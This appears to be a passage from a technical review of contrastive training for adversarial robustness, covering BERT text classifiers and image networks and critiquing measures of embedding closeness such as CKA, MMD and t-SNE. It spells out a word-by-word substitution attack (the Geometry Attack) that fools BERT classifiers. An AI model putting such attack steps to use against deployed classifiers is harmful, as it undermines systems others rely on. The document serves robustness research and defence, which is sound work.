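
Meng and colleagues apply InfoNCE to text. A clean text goes through a BERT encoder with weights θ_q, which training updates in the usual way. Its altered copy goes through a second encoder with weights θₖ, the momentum encoder. The two start out identical, and the second then trails the first:

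θₖ ← m θₖ + (1 − m) θ_q

With m close to 1, the momentum encoder changes slowly. This keeps new vectors comparable with the older ones in the queue of negatives, which holds vectors from earlier batches and drops the oldest as each new batch joins.

The queue provides far more negatives than a single batch, which holds only 192 texts for the long movie reviews in the IMDB dataset. Meng and colleagues tried queues of 8,192 to 65,536 vectors on AG's News, a collection of news items in four topics. The success rate of one attack fell from 77.8% with the shortest queue to 76.5% at 32,768, then rose to 76.7% with the longest. They attribute the rise to stale vectors, though a difference of 0.2 points could easily be noise.

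False negatives must be common in such a queue. IMDB has only two classes, so if positive and negative reviews are about equally frequent, about half of the queue shares the input's class. The method therefore pushes many texts of the same class apart, whatever benefit it brings.

The hard positives come from the Geometry Attack, which edits a text one word at a time so as to raise the contrastive loss:

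1. Compute the gradient v of the loss with respect to the sentence vector z. By the formula above, v leads away from the positive and towards the nearest negatives.
2. Compute the gradient with respect to each word's input vector and select the word with the longest one. If BERT splits a word into pieces, average their gradients first.
3. Hide that word and let a pretrained BERT propose up to 25 replacements that fit the context. Discard any candidate whose word vector has a cosine similarity below 0.5 to the original word's.
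4. Insert each remaining candidate in turn, compute the new sentence vector zⱼ, and calculate its projection onto v, which is (zⱼ − z) · v / ‖v‖. Keep the candidate with the largest projection.
5. Repeat from the first step with the edited text, without changing any word twice. Stop after 10 words (15 for IMDB) or a fifth of the text, whichever comes first.

The filter in step 3 is necessary because "good" and "terrible" fit equally well into many sentences. It uses word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to keep synonyms close and antonyms apart.

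Step 4 compares candidates by how far they move the sentence vector along v, the direction that raises the loss, rather than by how far they move it overall. Suppose v points along the first axis and two candidates move the vector by (0.3, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.1). The first movement is nearly twice as long, but the attack chooses the second because it goes farther along v. As printed, the rule takes the largest absolute projection, so a candidate with a projection of −0.6 would beat both of them even though it lowers the loss. This is probably a notation error, since the stated aim is to raise the loss.

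The limit in step 5 lets the attack change a larger share of the words in short texts than in long ones. An average AG's News item has 44 words, so the attack may change up to 8 of them, or 18%. An average IMDB review has 292 words, and the attack may change up to 15 of them, or 5%.

In one AG's News item about an insurance investigation, the attack changed "underwriters" to "agents", "misdemeanors" to "violations" and "pleaded guilty" to "testified guilty". The last phrase is odd English, but the topic is still clear. The attack takes 0.44 seconds per news item on average, compared with 2.48 for TextFooler. This speed lets Meng and colleagues generate new hard positives against the current encoder for every batch.

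### From hard positives to adversarial examples

The closeness explanation concerns the vector that the classification head receives, but the contrastive loss is applied to a different one. Meng and colleagues pass BERT's sentence embedding h through a small additional network g and apply the loss to the 128-dimensional output, z = g(h). After contrastive training, they discard g and feed h to the classification head.

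Two examples can be far apart in h and identical in z. If the projection network g kept only the first coordinate of h, it would map (1, 0) and (1, 5) to the same value, and the contrastive loss would treat the pair as perfectly aligned. A head that used the second coordinate of h would still receive inputs 5 units apart. Real projection networks are less extreme, but they are used so that h can keep information that z loses. Meng and colleagues explain that contrastive training could otherwise remove information that later tasks need. Some of the pulling together may therefore happen in g and not in h. Fine-tuning with labels then changes the encoder again over two to four passes through the training data.

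Another difficulty is that contrastive training doesn't include the test-time adversarial example. The method diagram in Meng and colleagues' paper shows the clean text, the hard positive and the adversarial example close together after training, but the loss pulls only the first two together. The idea that the adversarial example also moves closer is an inference. It is reasonable if synonym swaps tend to move the embedding in similar directions whatever the attacker's aim, because an encoder that becomes less sensitive to some swaps may become less sensitive to others.

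But the Geometry Attack chooses swaps that make a text resemble other texts, while the test-time attacker chooses ones that change the head's prediction. Meng and colleagues also measured the distance to adversarial examples and found that it shrank in the models they fine-tuned on clean texts.

### What image methods treat as a positive

Experiments with images show that robustness, at least, can carry over from attacks made without labels to attacks that use them. RoCL, a method from Kim and colleagues, runs PGD against the contrastive loss, without labels, and adds the resulting image to the positives of the clean view. They then trained a linear head on clean images only and attacked the whole classifier with ordinary PGD, which uses labels. Accuracy under this attack was 40.27%, compared with 0.63% for SimCLR. Accuracy on clean images was lower, at 83.71% compared with SimCLR's 91.25%.

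Robust accuracy depended heavily on how the training attack made the hard positives. When the attack minimised only the cosine similarity between the two embeddings, robust accuracy dropped to 9.30%. Maximising their squared distance instead gave 40.12%, almost as much as using the full contrastive loss. The gain doesn't seem to depend on using negatives in the attack, though the training loss used them in every case.

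Other methods give the adversarial copy a different role:

- ACL, from Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, pairs clean views with clean views and adversarial views with adversarial views in its best version.
- CLAE, from Ho and Vasconcelos (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples*, uses the copy as a harder positive for its own image and a harder negative for the other images in the batch.
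- A-InfoNCE, from Yu, Lou and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE*, treats the copy as a weaker positive, as a hard negative for other images, or as both.
- ANCHOR, from Bhattacharya, Bhattacharya and Chakraborty (2025), in *ANCHOR*, uses labels to make all images of a class positives for one another, along with their perturbed copies, and gives more weight to those farthest from the input.

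| Method | Reported gain | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 0.63% to 40.27%, compared with SimCLR | PGD, 20 steps |
| ACL | 49.36% to 52.82%, compared with no pretraining | PGD |
| CLAE | 53.79% to 55.52% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with SimCLR | none |
| A-InfoNCE | 38.98% to 42.96% when added to RoCL | PGD, 20 steps |
| ANCHOR | 53.09% to 54.10%, compared with the nearest rival | PGD, 20 steps |
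| ANCHOR | 45.70% to 46.07%, compared with the same rival | AutoAttack |

All the figures except CLAE's are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of about 8/255. They aren't comparable across rows, because ACL's networks were also adversarially trained with labels after the contrastive stage, while the RoCL and A-InfoNCE results come from a linear head on a fixed encoder. CLAE's row has no attack because Ho and Vasconcelos used hard positives to improve embeddings of clean images and say robustness was not their goal.

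ACL provides the most direct comparison of pairings. When Jiang and colleagues paired adversarial views with clean ones, robust accuracy after fine-tuning was 52.11%. The version that never pairs the two reached 52.82%, and using only adversarial pairs gave 50.12%. The gain therefore didn't require explicitly pulling clean and adversarial embeddings together. Training may still pull them together indirectly, since all the versions share their main weights, and a network that gives similar embeddings to many perturbed copies of an image will probably give the unperturbed image a similar embedding too.

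However, the shared weights don't determine robustness by themselves. ACL keeps separate settings for clean and adversarial images in batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network to a standard range. When Jiang and colleagues fixed the encoder and trained a linear head adversarially, robust accuracy was 44.22% with the adversarial settings and 0.28% with the clean settings.

Yu and colleagues argue that pulling an image too strongly towards its adversarial copy does harm. An attack on the contrastive loss moves the copy's embedding towards those of other images. If the copy of a cat image ends up next to a truck image, training pulls the clean cat towards the copy, and so towards the truck, while also pushing the cat away from the truck. Yu and colleagues call this conflict identity confusion.

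Their weaker positives reduce it by dividing the movement unequally between the clean and adversarial embeddings. A number α sets the clean embedding's share, and the adversarial embedding's share is the remainder. At α = 0.5 both move equally, as in ordinary InfoNCE. At α = 1 only the clean embedding moves, and in their experiment all images collapsed to a single point. The best values of α were below 0.5, though performance began to fall when α was below 0.2.

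The improvement in robustness from this part of the method was small. In a simplified version, a fixed α below 0.5 raised clean accuracy from 78.90% to 81.29% but left robust accuracy at about 50.2%. Adjusting α during training, according to the distance between an image's clean and adversarial embeddings, brought robust accuracy to 51.37%. The full method improved a stronger baseline, AdvCL, from 51.00% to 52.65%. The full method also moved the embeddings of different images farther apart, so these gains too could come from that separation.

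ANCHOR is the only one of these methods whose original comparison includes AutoAttack, where its lead shrinks to 0.37 points from 1.01 under PGD. Bhattacharya and colleagues didn't train a version without the extra weight on hard positives, so the effect of that weighting is unknown. They also didn't measure distances between embeddings. They use "hard positive" more broadly, to include different images of the same class as well as altered copies of one image.

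Stronger attacks also shrink some of the other gains. Bhattacharya and colleagues reproduce earlier results in which ACL leads TRADES by 1.41 points under PGD (52.82% vs. 51.41%) but by only 0.20 points under AutoAttack (45.61% vs. 45.41%).

Published AutoAttack results for RoCL differ widely. The same comparison gives 28.38%, almost 12 points below its PGD result, while Gupta and colleagues report 40.8%, less than 3 points below theirs. The clean accuracies suggest that the lower figure is for ResNet-18 and the higher one for ResNet-50, but a change of architecture seems unlikely to explain such different drops. Either way, RoCL keeps much of its advantage over SimCLR under AutoAttack. When Gupta and colleagues removed suspected false negatives, their figure for RoCL rose to 43.1%, and their figure for ACL rose from 39.8% to 41.3%.

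## Measures of how close clean and adversarial embeddings are

Researchers have measured the distance between clean and adversarial embeddings in at least six ways. Some measures compare each adversarial embedding with its own clean partner. Others compare the whole set of adversarial embeddings with the whole set of clean ones, so they can't detect an attack that moves every embedding a long way but leaves the set unchanged.

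In the formulas below, hᵢ is the embedding of clean example i, hᵢ′ is the embedding of its adversarial copy, and n is the number of examples.

### Measures on matched pairs

The simplest measure is the average clean-adversarial distance. Meng and colleagues call a clean example and its adversarial copy a positive pair and define

d_pos = (1/n) Σᵢ d(hᵢ, hᵢ′)

These positive pairs differ from the ones in their contrastive training, which consist of a clean text and its hard positive. For comparison, they also average the distances between examples that don't belong together:

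d_neg = 1/(2n(n−1)) · Σ over i ≠ j of [ d(hᵢ, hⱼ) + d(hᵢ, hⱼ′) ]

Their third number is the difference δ = d_neg − d_pos, which is large when partners are close and other examples are far away. Meng and colleagues give 2(M−1) as the denominator of d_neg, where M is their number of examples. This is probably a slip, because it would make the result M times too large. They also don't specify the distance d, which matters because some distances depend on the embeddings' overall scale. None of the three numbers uses class labels, so two news items on the same topic count as a negative pair.

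Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, divide by the network's own scale instead of subtracting:

d_norm = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − hᵢ′‖ / median ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖

A value of 0.1 means that the attack moves embeddings by an average of one tenth of the median distance between pairs of clean embeddings.

Their second measure uses ranks instead of distances. For each adversarial embedding, they find the ten nearest clean embeddings and check whether its own clean partner is among them. The neighbour recovery R₁₀ is the share of examples for which it is. With 1,000 clean embeddings, a randomly chosen set of ten would include the partner 1% of the time. Recovery can't detect differences between small displacements once it reaches its maximum of 1. In the raw embeddings of their networks, normalised displacements of 0.021 and 0.031 both went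 with a recovery of 1.000.

### Measures on whole sets

Bui, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Achieving Efficient Robustness with Adversarial Supervised Contrastive Learning*, argue that distances within a class mean little without the distances between classes, since training can shrink both. They use cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For each clean image, d⁺ averages its distance to the other images of its class, both clean and adversarial, and d⁻ averages its distance to the images of all other classes. The relative intra-class divergence is the ratio

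d_r = d⁺ / d⁻

A low ratio means that classes are compact and far apart. One of their networks had larger distances within classes than a rival but a smaller ratio, so the absolute and relative measures can rank networks in opposite orders. The ratio measures how compact the classes are under attack. It is sometimes described as the divergence between images and their adversarial examples, but it never compares an image with its own adversarial copy, which is excluded from the set of same-class images.

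Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two clouds of points without using labels or partners. It needs a similarity function, usually k(u, v) = exp(−γ‖u − v‖²), which is 1 for identical points and near 0 for distant ones. Then

MMD² = mean k(hᵢ, hⱼ) + mean k(hᵢ′, hⱼ′) − 2 · mean k(hᵢ, hⱼ′)

where each mean runs over all i and j. If the two clouds coincide, all three means are equal and the result is 0. Ismalej and colleagues set γ to 1 over the squared median distance in the pooled data, which makes the result independent of scale.

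They also shuffle the clean and adversarial labels 1,000 times and report how often the shuffled data give an MMD² at least as large as the original. A fraction near 1 means the clean and adversarial embeddings are more alike than random halves of the same data would be, which is a stronger result than failing to find a difference. This is expected when every adversarial embedding lies very close to its clean partner, so the pairing affects the test result even though the MMD² formula doesn't use it.

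Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is harder to place. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it in 2019 for comparing layers and networks. To compare clean and adversarial embeddings, let row i of a matrix X be hᵢ minus the average clean embedding, and let row i of Y be hᵢ′ minus the average adversarial one. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖ )

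where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. An equivalent calculation makes two tables of inner products, one for every pair of clean examples and one for every pair of adversarial examples, and measures how well the tables agree. CKA is 1 if they are proportional. It uses the pairing, because row i must refer to the same example in both tables, but it doesn't measure the distance between partners. If an attack adds the same enormous vector to every embedding, subtracting the averages removes it and CKA is still 1.

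### Three attacks on four points

A small invented example shows how far these measures can disagree. As in the earlier example, embeddings have two coordinates, and the head predicts cat when the first is positive and truck when it is negative. The clean cats are at (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the clean trucks at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). Consider three attacks:

- Swap sends each cat to the position of the truck at the same height, and each truck to the position of that cat.
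- Slide moves all four points up by 6, parallel to the boundary.
- Cross moves each point 2.2 straight towards the boundary, so that it ends up 0.2 past it.

| Measure | Swap | Slide | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels under attack | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Mean distance d_pos | 4 | 6 | 2.2 |
| Difference δ | −1.18 | −0.84 | 0.79 |
| Normalised displacement | 1 | 1.5 | 0.55 |
| Relative intra-class divergence | 1.2 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
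| Linear CKA | 1 | 1 | 0.28 |
| MMD² (γ = 1/16) | 0 | 1.01 | 0.11 |
| Recovery among the single nearest neighbour | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Cross leaves the embeddings closest to their partners in both raw and normalised distance, yet it changes every label, while Slide leaves them farthest away without changing any. MMD² is 0 for Swap because each of the four occupied positions holds one clean and one adversarial embedding. CKA is 1 for both Swap and Slide because mirroring and shifting the points both preserve the relations among them.

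Slide has the best relative divergence, as it should, but this result depends on where the origin is. Adding 100 to the first coordinate of every embedding and adjusting the head's constants to match does not change any predictions, but it raises Slide's ratio from 0.36 to 1.10 because cosine distance depends on angles measured from the origin.

### The same classifier with different distances

That shift is one case of a more general problem. The plain rescaling described earlier multiplies every embedding by c and divides the head's weights by c. The normalised displacement and the relative divergence don't change, because they are ratios and c cancels. The difference δ is calculated with ordinary distance, so it is multiplied by c. A positive δ can therefore take any positive value without changing the classifier's behaviour.

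Ratios aren't safe from other changes. Let A be any invertible matrix. Replace every embedding h by Ah, and every weight vector w_k by A⁻ᵀw_k, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. The new score for class k is

(A⁻ᵀw_k) · (Ah) + b_k = w_kᵀ A⁻¹ A h + b_k = w_k · h + b_k

which is the old score. This holds for every input, clean or perturbed. The loss and its gradient with respect to the input are therefore the same too, and every attack finds the same adversarial examples as before. Robust accuracy can't change. But each displacement d has become Ad, and its length may be quite different.

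If A is a rotation or a reflection, distances between embeddings stay the same. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) proves that rotation and uniform scaling also leave linear CKA unchanged, but that unequal stretching generally changes it. Suppose A divides the second coordinate by ten in the example above. The normalised displacement falls from 1.5 to 0.15 for Slide but stays at 0.55 for Cross, so Cross now has the larger displacement. CKA for Cross rises from 0.28 to 0.97, although all four labels are still wrong. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves the stronger result that pairs of networks can compute the same function while their linear CKA tends to zero.

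The same embeddings can also go with different robustness, because robustness depends on the head, which none of the six measures uses. If the task were to separate upper points from lower ones, with the boundary along the horizontal axis, Slide would change two of the four labels, but all the distances between embeddings would stay the same.

No closeness measure of this kind determines robust accuracy by itself. Two networks can have the same robust accuracy on every attack but different normalised displacements. If a study reports only the displacements, readers can't tell whether it found a more robust network or a different choice of coordinates.

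### How much freedom training leaves

One can reply that the argument only shows what is possible, and that training favours some choices of A over others. For example, many training methods penalise large weights. Shrinking one direction of the embedding tenfold requires head weights ten times as large in that direction, which increases a squared penalty on those weights a hundredfold. The penalty therefore discourages shrinking directions that the head uses, but not directions where the head's weights are zero.

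The architecture also limits A, but it still allows unequal stretching. Many layers end in a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. In a simple fully connected network, doubling the incoming weights and bias of one such unit doubles that coordinate of the embedding for every input, and halving the head's weights on that coordinate restores the scores. The network's architecture stays the same.

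Some methods scale all embeddings to length 1, which restricts A further. A must then preserve the length of every embedding, and if the embeddings cover the sphere, only rotations and reflections do. These don't change distances or CKA. But one can also apply any invertible A and scale the results back to length 1. If the head undoes A and has no bias terms, this multiplies all the class scores of an input by the same positive number, so the label stays the same even though the distances have changed. The network's confidence also changes, which would usually affect the training loss.

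If the head's weight vectors are fixed, A must leave every score unchanged, which fixes the part of each displacement that matters for classification. But with ten classes and 512 coordinates, A can still stretch or shrink at least 502 dimensions. In the example with cats and trucks, dividing the second coordinate by ten required no change to the head because the head ignored that coordinate.

Comparisons of closeness are most trustworthy when made at the same layer of networks with the same architecture and nearly the same training. Even then, a contrastive loss acts directly on the embeddings and may change their scale in some directions more than others. That would make clean and adversarial embeddings appear closer without improving robustness.

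One way to get a measure that no A can change is to rescale the clean embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, apply the same transformation to the adversarial ones, and then measure distances. But Kornblith and colleagues show that no statistic with this invariance can measure meaningful similarity when embeddings have more dimensions than there are data points. With so few points, a suitable A can turn almost any arrangement into almost any other, so the statistic must give nearly all arrangements the same value. However, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, point out that the last layers of a network often have fewer dimensions than the dataset has points. A 512-dimensional embedding of 10,000 test images is one example. The practical drawback in such cases is that equalising the variance also magnifies directions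 that contain mostly noise.

### Tests of CKA

Davari and colleagues tested CKA mainly by altering one copy of a set of embeddings and comparing it with the original. They prove what happens when part of the set moves a distance c in one direction while a share ρ stays in place. As c grows, CKA approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖² / E‖x‖² · √D

where m is the mean of the embeddings that stayed in place, E‖x‖² is the average squared length, and D estimates how many directions the embeddings vary in. (All of this is calculated after subtracting the overall average from the original set.)

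The formula also covers a single outlier, because after centring, moving one point to the left has the same effect as moving all the others to the right. For 10,000 embeddings with a D of 100 and an outlier that started at a typical distance from the average, the limit is about 1/9,999 times 10, or 0.001. Two sets that are identical at 9,999 of 10,000 points can have a CKA of almost zero if the remaining point is far enough away.

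One experiment with a CIFAR-10 network moved the embeddings of one class in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and moved embeddings quickly fell towards 0, while a single linear classifier still labelled more than 90% of both sets correctly. Moving the embedding of one image instead of a whole class also lowered CKA, but the embedding had to move much farther. Another experiment multiplied artificial embeddings by random invertible matrices, and CKA between the original and multiplied embeddings fell to 0 even when the matrix entries were small.

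They also retrained a network to produce chosen CKA values between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. The original network was 85.9% accurate. Raising CKA between all layers gave an accuracy of 85.5%, and lowering it gave 85.4%. Other versions, whose layer-by-layer CKA charts were made to resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot, were at least 85.3% accurate.

Davari and colleagues say that they don't mean to cast doubt on earlier work with CKA, and that some of these changes may not occur in many applications. None of the experiments compared clean with adversarial inputs, but attacks might well produce such changes. If an attack moves a few images a long way and leaves the rest almost in place, CKA will mostly reflect those few.

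CKA can also be too insensitive. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) derives a bound on 1 − CKA that grows with the square of a small perturbation, so embeddings may shift far enough to cross a nearby decision boundary while CKA remains at 0.99. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment that removed low-variance directions from a network's embeddings. CKA with the original embeddings was still high after accuracy had fallen by over 15 percent.

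Later work has concentrated on sampling error. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the usual estimate of CKA can be too high when the sample is small, and *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that the error grows with the number of dimensions the embeddings actually use. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that the usual estimate rose after adding random noise or shuffling which points corresponded, though neither creates any real similarity. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that noise can also lower CKA, if one of two otherwise identical representations contains enough irrelevant noise.

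A common correction replaces the three quantities in the CKA formula with unbiased estimates, but the resulting ratio is still biased. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) show that CKA has no unbiased estimator and propose a related distance that has one. This distance solves the sampling problem but not the problem of coordinates, which would remain even with infinitely many images.

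Ding, Denain and Steinhardt found in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that common similarity measures often disagree, even on whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and stating which kind of similarity each one captures.

### Why t-SNE plots can't show distances

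Papers on robustness often support a claim of closeness with a t-SNE plot, which arranges high-dimensional points on a page. For each point i, t-SNE turns distances into probabilities:

p(j given i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over all points other than i. The method sets each σᵢ so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. It then searches for positions on the page that give similar probabilities under a second formula.

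Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor, exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this fact to show that data with strong clusters and data with almost none can produce exactly the same plots.

Embeddings with very different normalised displacements can produce the same t-SNE plot. Suppose clean and adversarial partners are 1 apart and unrelated clean examples are 3 apart, so the normalised displacement is 0.33. If every point then gets its own new coordinate, set to √500 for that point and 0 for all the others, every squared distance grows by 1,000. The t-SNE plot stays the same, but partners are now 31.64 apart and unrelated examples 31.76. The normalised displacement rises to 0.996, so partners are hardly closer than unrelated examples.

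Bergam and colleagues also prove the converse, that two datasets with almost the same distances can give completely different t-SNE plots. They made 200 points nearly equidistant, with squared distances varying by no more than about 1%, and obtained strikingly different plots. t-SNE also limits how far away an outlier can appear. However extreme the point was in the data, no plot can separate it from the rest by much more than about 3.3 times their spread, and in practice the separation is usually far smaller. An adversarial embedding that lies far from every cluster could therefore appear inside one.

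Adding points to a plot can also rearrange the others. Bergam and colleagues started with 400 points that formed two clear clusters in 2,000 dimensions. Adding one point at the overall average destroyed the clusters in the plot. Including adversarial examples may thus change where the clean ones appear. In preliminary experiments, UMAP, a popular alternative, showed similar weaknesses, though a single added point disturbed it less.

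t-SNE isn't useless, since earlier proofs show that sufficiently well-separated clusters do appear as clusters. The trouble comes from reading lengths off the page. Meng and colleagues connect each clean text to its adversarial copy with a dotted line and conclude from the lines that their training brings partners closer. But each network has its own plot, and they rescale the axes of every plot to run from 0 to 1, so a shorter line in one plot than in another is not evidence of a shorter distance. Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, go further and take clearer class boundaries in a t-SNE plot of clean images as a sign of robustness.

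Distances calculated after such a projection have the same problem. Ismalej and colleagues base their main results on three-dimensional coordinates from a method called M-PHATE, which first builds a graph of similar points. They link each clean embedding to its adversarial partner with strength exp(−(dᵢ/σ)²), where dᵢ is the distance between the two and σ is the average of these distances. If every dᵢ doubles, σ doubles too, and the link strengths don't change. If the graph has no other links between the clean and adversarial sets, as their description implies, an attack that shifts all embeddings by the same vector gives the same graph whatever the vector's length. They also report values for the raw 64-dimensional embeddings, which are safer to use.

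### Layers, averages and worst cases

Even a sound measure gives different results at different layers. Ghofrani and colleagues calculated CKA between clean and adversarial embeddings layer by layer and found that ordinary networks showed the largest differences near the output. In a network trained both contrastively and adversarially, CKA dipped in the middle layers instead. A study that measured only an early layer could find clean and adversarial embeddings close together in nearly every network, including those that an attack fools completely.

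Closeness should be measured on the embedding that the classification head receives. This matters particularly for methods that apply the contrastive loss to the output of a projection network. Bui and colleagues compared the options on CIFAR-10. Relative to applying the loss directly to the embedding, a linear projection raised robust accuracy by about 0.4 points on average, while a two-layer nonlinear projection lowered it by about 0.8. They attribute the drop to weaker compactness in the embedding, but they don't report compactness for the three versions.

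Averages over inputs can mislead too, because robust accuracy is the fraction of inputs still classified correctly under attack. Suppose the embeddings of 100 correctly classified images each lie 1 unit from the nearest decision boundary, and attacks move them straight towards it. In one network, every embedding moves 0.9 units and no label changes. In another, 80 embeddings move 0.1 units and 20 move 2, so the average is only 0.48 but 20 labels change. Based on the average alone, the second network's clean and adversarial embeddings are closer, and readers might expect it to be more robust. Reporting the full distribution of displacements alongside the distances to the boundary would avoid this mistake.

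The average displacement also depends on which attacks are included. If a study includes only successful attacks, a more robust network contributes fewer examples, and they come from the images that were easiest to attack. The average can then rise or fall because the set of images has changed, even if the displacement for each image stays the same.

Finally, a displacement measured with an attack is only a lower bound on the worst case. The no-flip guarantee depends on the largest displacement that any allowed perturbation can cause, but an attack on the label is designed only to find a wrong answer. Ghofrani and colleagues also ran attacks that ignore the classification head and maximise the encoder's contrastive loss. These probably come closer to the largest displacement, but they can also miss it.

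## The BERT study that credited robustness to closer embeddings

Meng and colleagues reported both how often attacks succeed and how far those attacks move embeddings for the same models, so their results allow a fairly direct test of the closeness explanation. Besides AG's News and IMDB, they used DBpedia, where the task is to sort texts into 14 topics, and Yelp, where the task, as in IMDB, is to classify reviews as positive or negative.

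Training had a contrastive stage without labels, which some models skipped, followed by fine-tuning with labels. In the contrastive stage, BERT learned to match each text with either a hard positive from the Geometry Attack or a back-translation (the text machine-translated into a Romance language and back). Fine-tuning used either clean texts alone or clean texts plus adversarial ones. The Geometry Attack generated new adversarial texts for every batch, this time targeting the classification loss.

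Each model was tested against four word-substitution attacks: the same classification version of the Geometry Attack, TextFooler, PWWS (which chooses words and replacements by their effect on the model's scores) and BAE-R (which takes its replacements from BERT). The table shows each attack's success rate on AG's News, as a percentage of the texts that the model classified correctly before the attack.

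| Contrastive stage | Fine-tuning | Geometry | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE-R | Clean-adversarial distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | clean | 86.2 | 87.6 | 63.6 | 17.9 | 2.4 |
| Back-translation | clean | 80.6 | 84.6 | 63.1 | 17.7 | not reported |
| Hard positives | clean | 76.5 | 80.7 | 55.9 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| None | adversarial | 20.7 | 25.1 | 26.1 | 10.7 | 0.7 |
| Hard positives | adversarial | 18.7 | 23.5 | 24.7 | 9.7 | 0.7 |

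All five models had a clean accuracy of 94.2% to 94.4%. Robust accuracy under the Geometry Attack was 13.0% with neither hard positives nor adversarial training, 22.2% with hard positives alone, 74.9% with adversarial training alone and 76.7% with both.

### How much each kind of training helped

With clean fine-tuning, hard positives lowered the success rate of every attack on every dataset, by between 2.7 and 14.5 points. The largest drop was for the Geometry Attack on IMDB, from 98.7% to 84.2%. Adding hard positives to adversarial training also lowered all 16 success rates, but only by 0.8 to 3.3 points. Meng and colleagues report one figure per model and attack, and don't show how much the results vary between training runs. They attacked 1,000 reviews on IMDB, so sampling error alone is about 1.6 points for a rate near 50%. All 16 rates are unlikely to have dropped by chance, although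 they come from only four pairs of models.

On AG's News, back-translation also helped, gaining 5.6 points against the Geometry Attack but only 0.5 against PWWS. Hard positives gained 9.7 and 7.7 points, respectively. Ordinary paraphrases therefore account for some of the benefit of contrastive training, and attack-generated ones add to it.

Adversarial training had a much larger effect, but part of it was specific to the attack used in training. On IMDB, it lowered the Geometry Attack's success rate from 98.7% to 51.4%, but lowered PWWS's only from 99.2% to 79.1%.

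The limits on how many words an attack could change were the same for every model, so the comparison is fair at those limits. A larger search might still shrink the gains. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that in text retrieval, the benefit of adversarial training looked much larger under a search of at most 128 steps than under a wider search of up to 512.

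The contrastive stage also helped when it used texts from a different dataset. Meng and colleagues trained on hard positives from DBpedia, which consists of Wikipedia texts, and then fine-tuned on clean news items or film reviews. The Geometry Attack's success rate fell from 86.2% to 79.2% on AG's News and from 98.7% to 92.3% on IMDB. On AG's News, this is about three quarters of the gain from in-domain pretraining. On IMDB, it is less than half, even though DBpedia has 560,000 training texts and IMDB only 25,000. Contrastive training seems to make BERT less sensitive to word swaps in general, as the closeness explanation requires. But Meng and colleagues didn't report distances for these models, so we don't know whether the embeddings moved closer together.

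### Distance ratios for all four datasets

The table gives the ratio d_pos/d_neg, where d_pos is the published average distance from a text to its adversarial copy and d_neg is the published average distance from a text to unrelated texts. Using a ratio cancels the embeddings' overall scale. The Geometry Attack's success rate is in brackets.

| Dataset | No contrastive stage, clean | Hard positives, clean | No contrastive stage, adversarial | Hard positives, adversarial |
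|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 0.62 (86.2%) | 0.45 (76.5%) | 0.17 (20.7%) | 0.16 (18.7%) |
| Yelp | 0.95 (94.6%) | 0.73 (88.6%) | 0.22 (38.8%) | 0.15 (35.6%) |
| IMDB | 0.81 (98.7%) | 0.61 (84.2%) | 0.18 (51.4%) | 0.16 (48.7%) |
| DBpedia | 0.58 (79.6%) | 0.45 (73.6%) | 0.08 (13.9%) | 0.08 (12.4%) |

The 0.95 for Yelp means that the attack moved a review's embedding almost as far as the average distance to an unrelated review.

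These ratios would be meaningless if Meng and colleagues had computed the distance between unrelated texts with their formula as printed, which lacks a factor of M, the number of texts. The published values show that they didn't. The distance from a text to its own adversarial copy can't exceed the distance from the text to some other text plus the distance from there to the copy. Averaged over all pairs, this means that d_pos is at most twice d_neg. With M = 1,000, the printed formula would imply that the 3.9 reported for AG's News stands for a true average of 0.0039, and d_pos could then be at most 0.0078. It is 2.4, so the error is almost certainly only in the printed formula. (The values also rule out cosine distance, which never exceeds 2.)

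Within each dataset, ranking the four models by the ratio gives the same order as ranking them by success rate. The closeness explanation predicts this, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The published distances are rounded to one decimal place, so the order of the two adversarially trained models by ratio is certain only for Yelp. More importantly, the comparison involves just two changes to training, repeated on four datasets. Anything else that both changes improve, such as the distance from clean embeddings to the boundary, could produce the same order.

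Across datasets, the ratio predicts the success rate only roughly. The rank correlation between them is 0.96 over all 16 models, largely because adversarial training lowers both so much. Among the eight adversarially trained models, the correlation is 0.69, and models with similar ratios can have very different success rates. Without a contrastive stage, the ratio is 0.17 on AG's News and 0.18 on IMDB, while the success rates are 20.7% and 51.4%. With hard positives, the ratio is 0.16 on both datasets, but the success rates are 18.7% and 48.7%.

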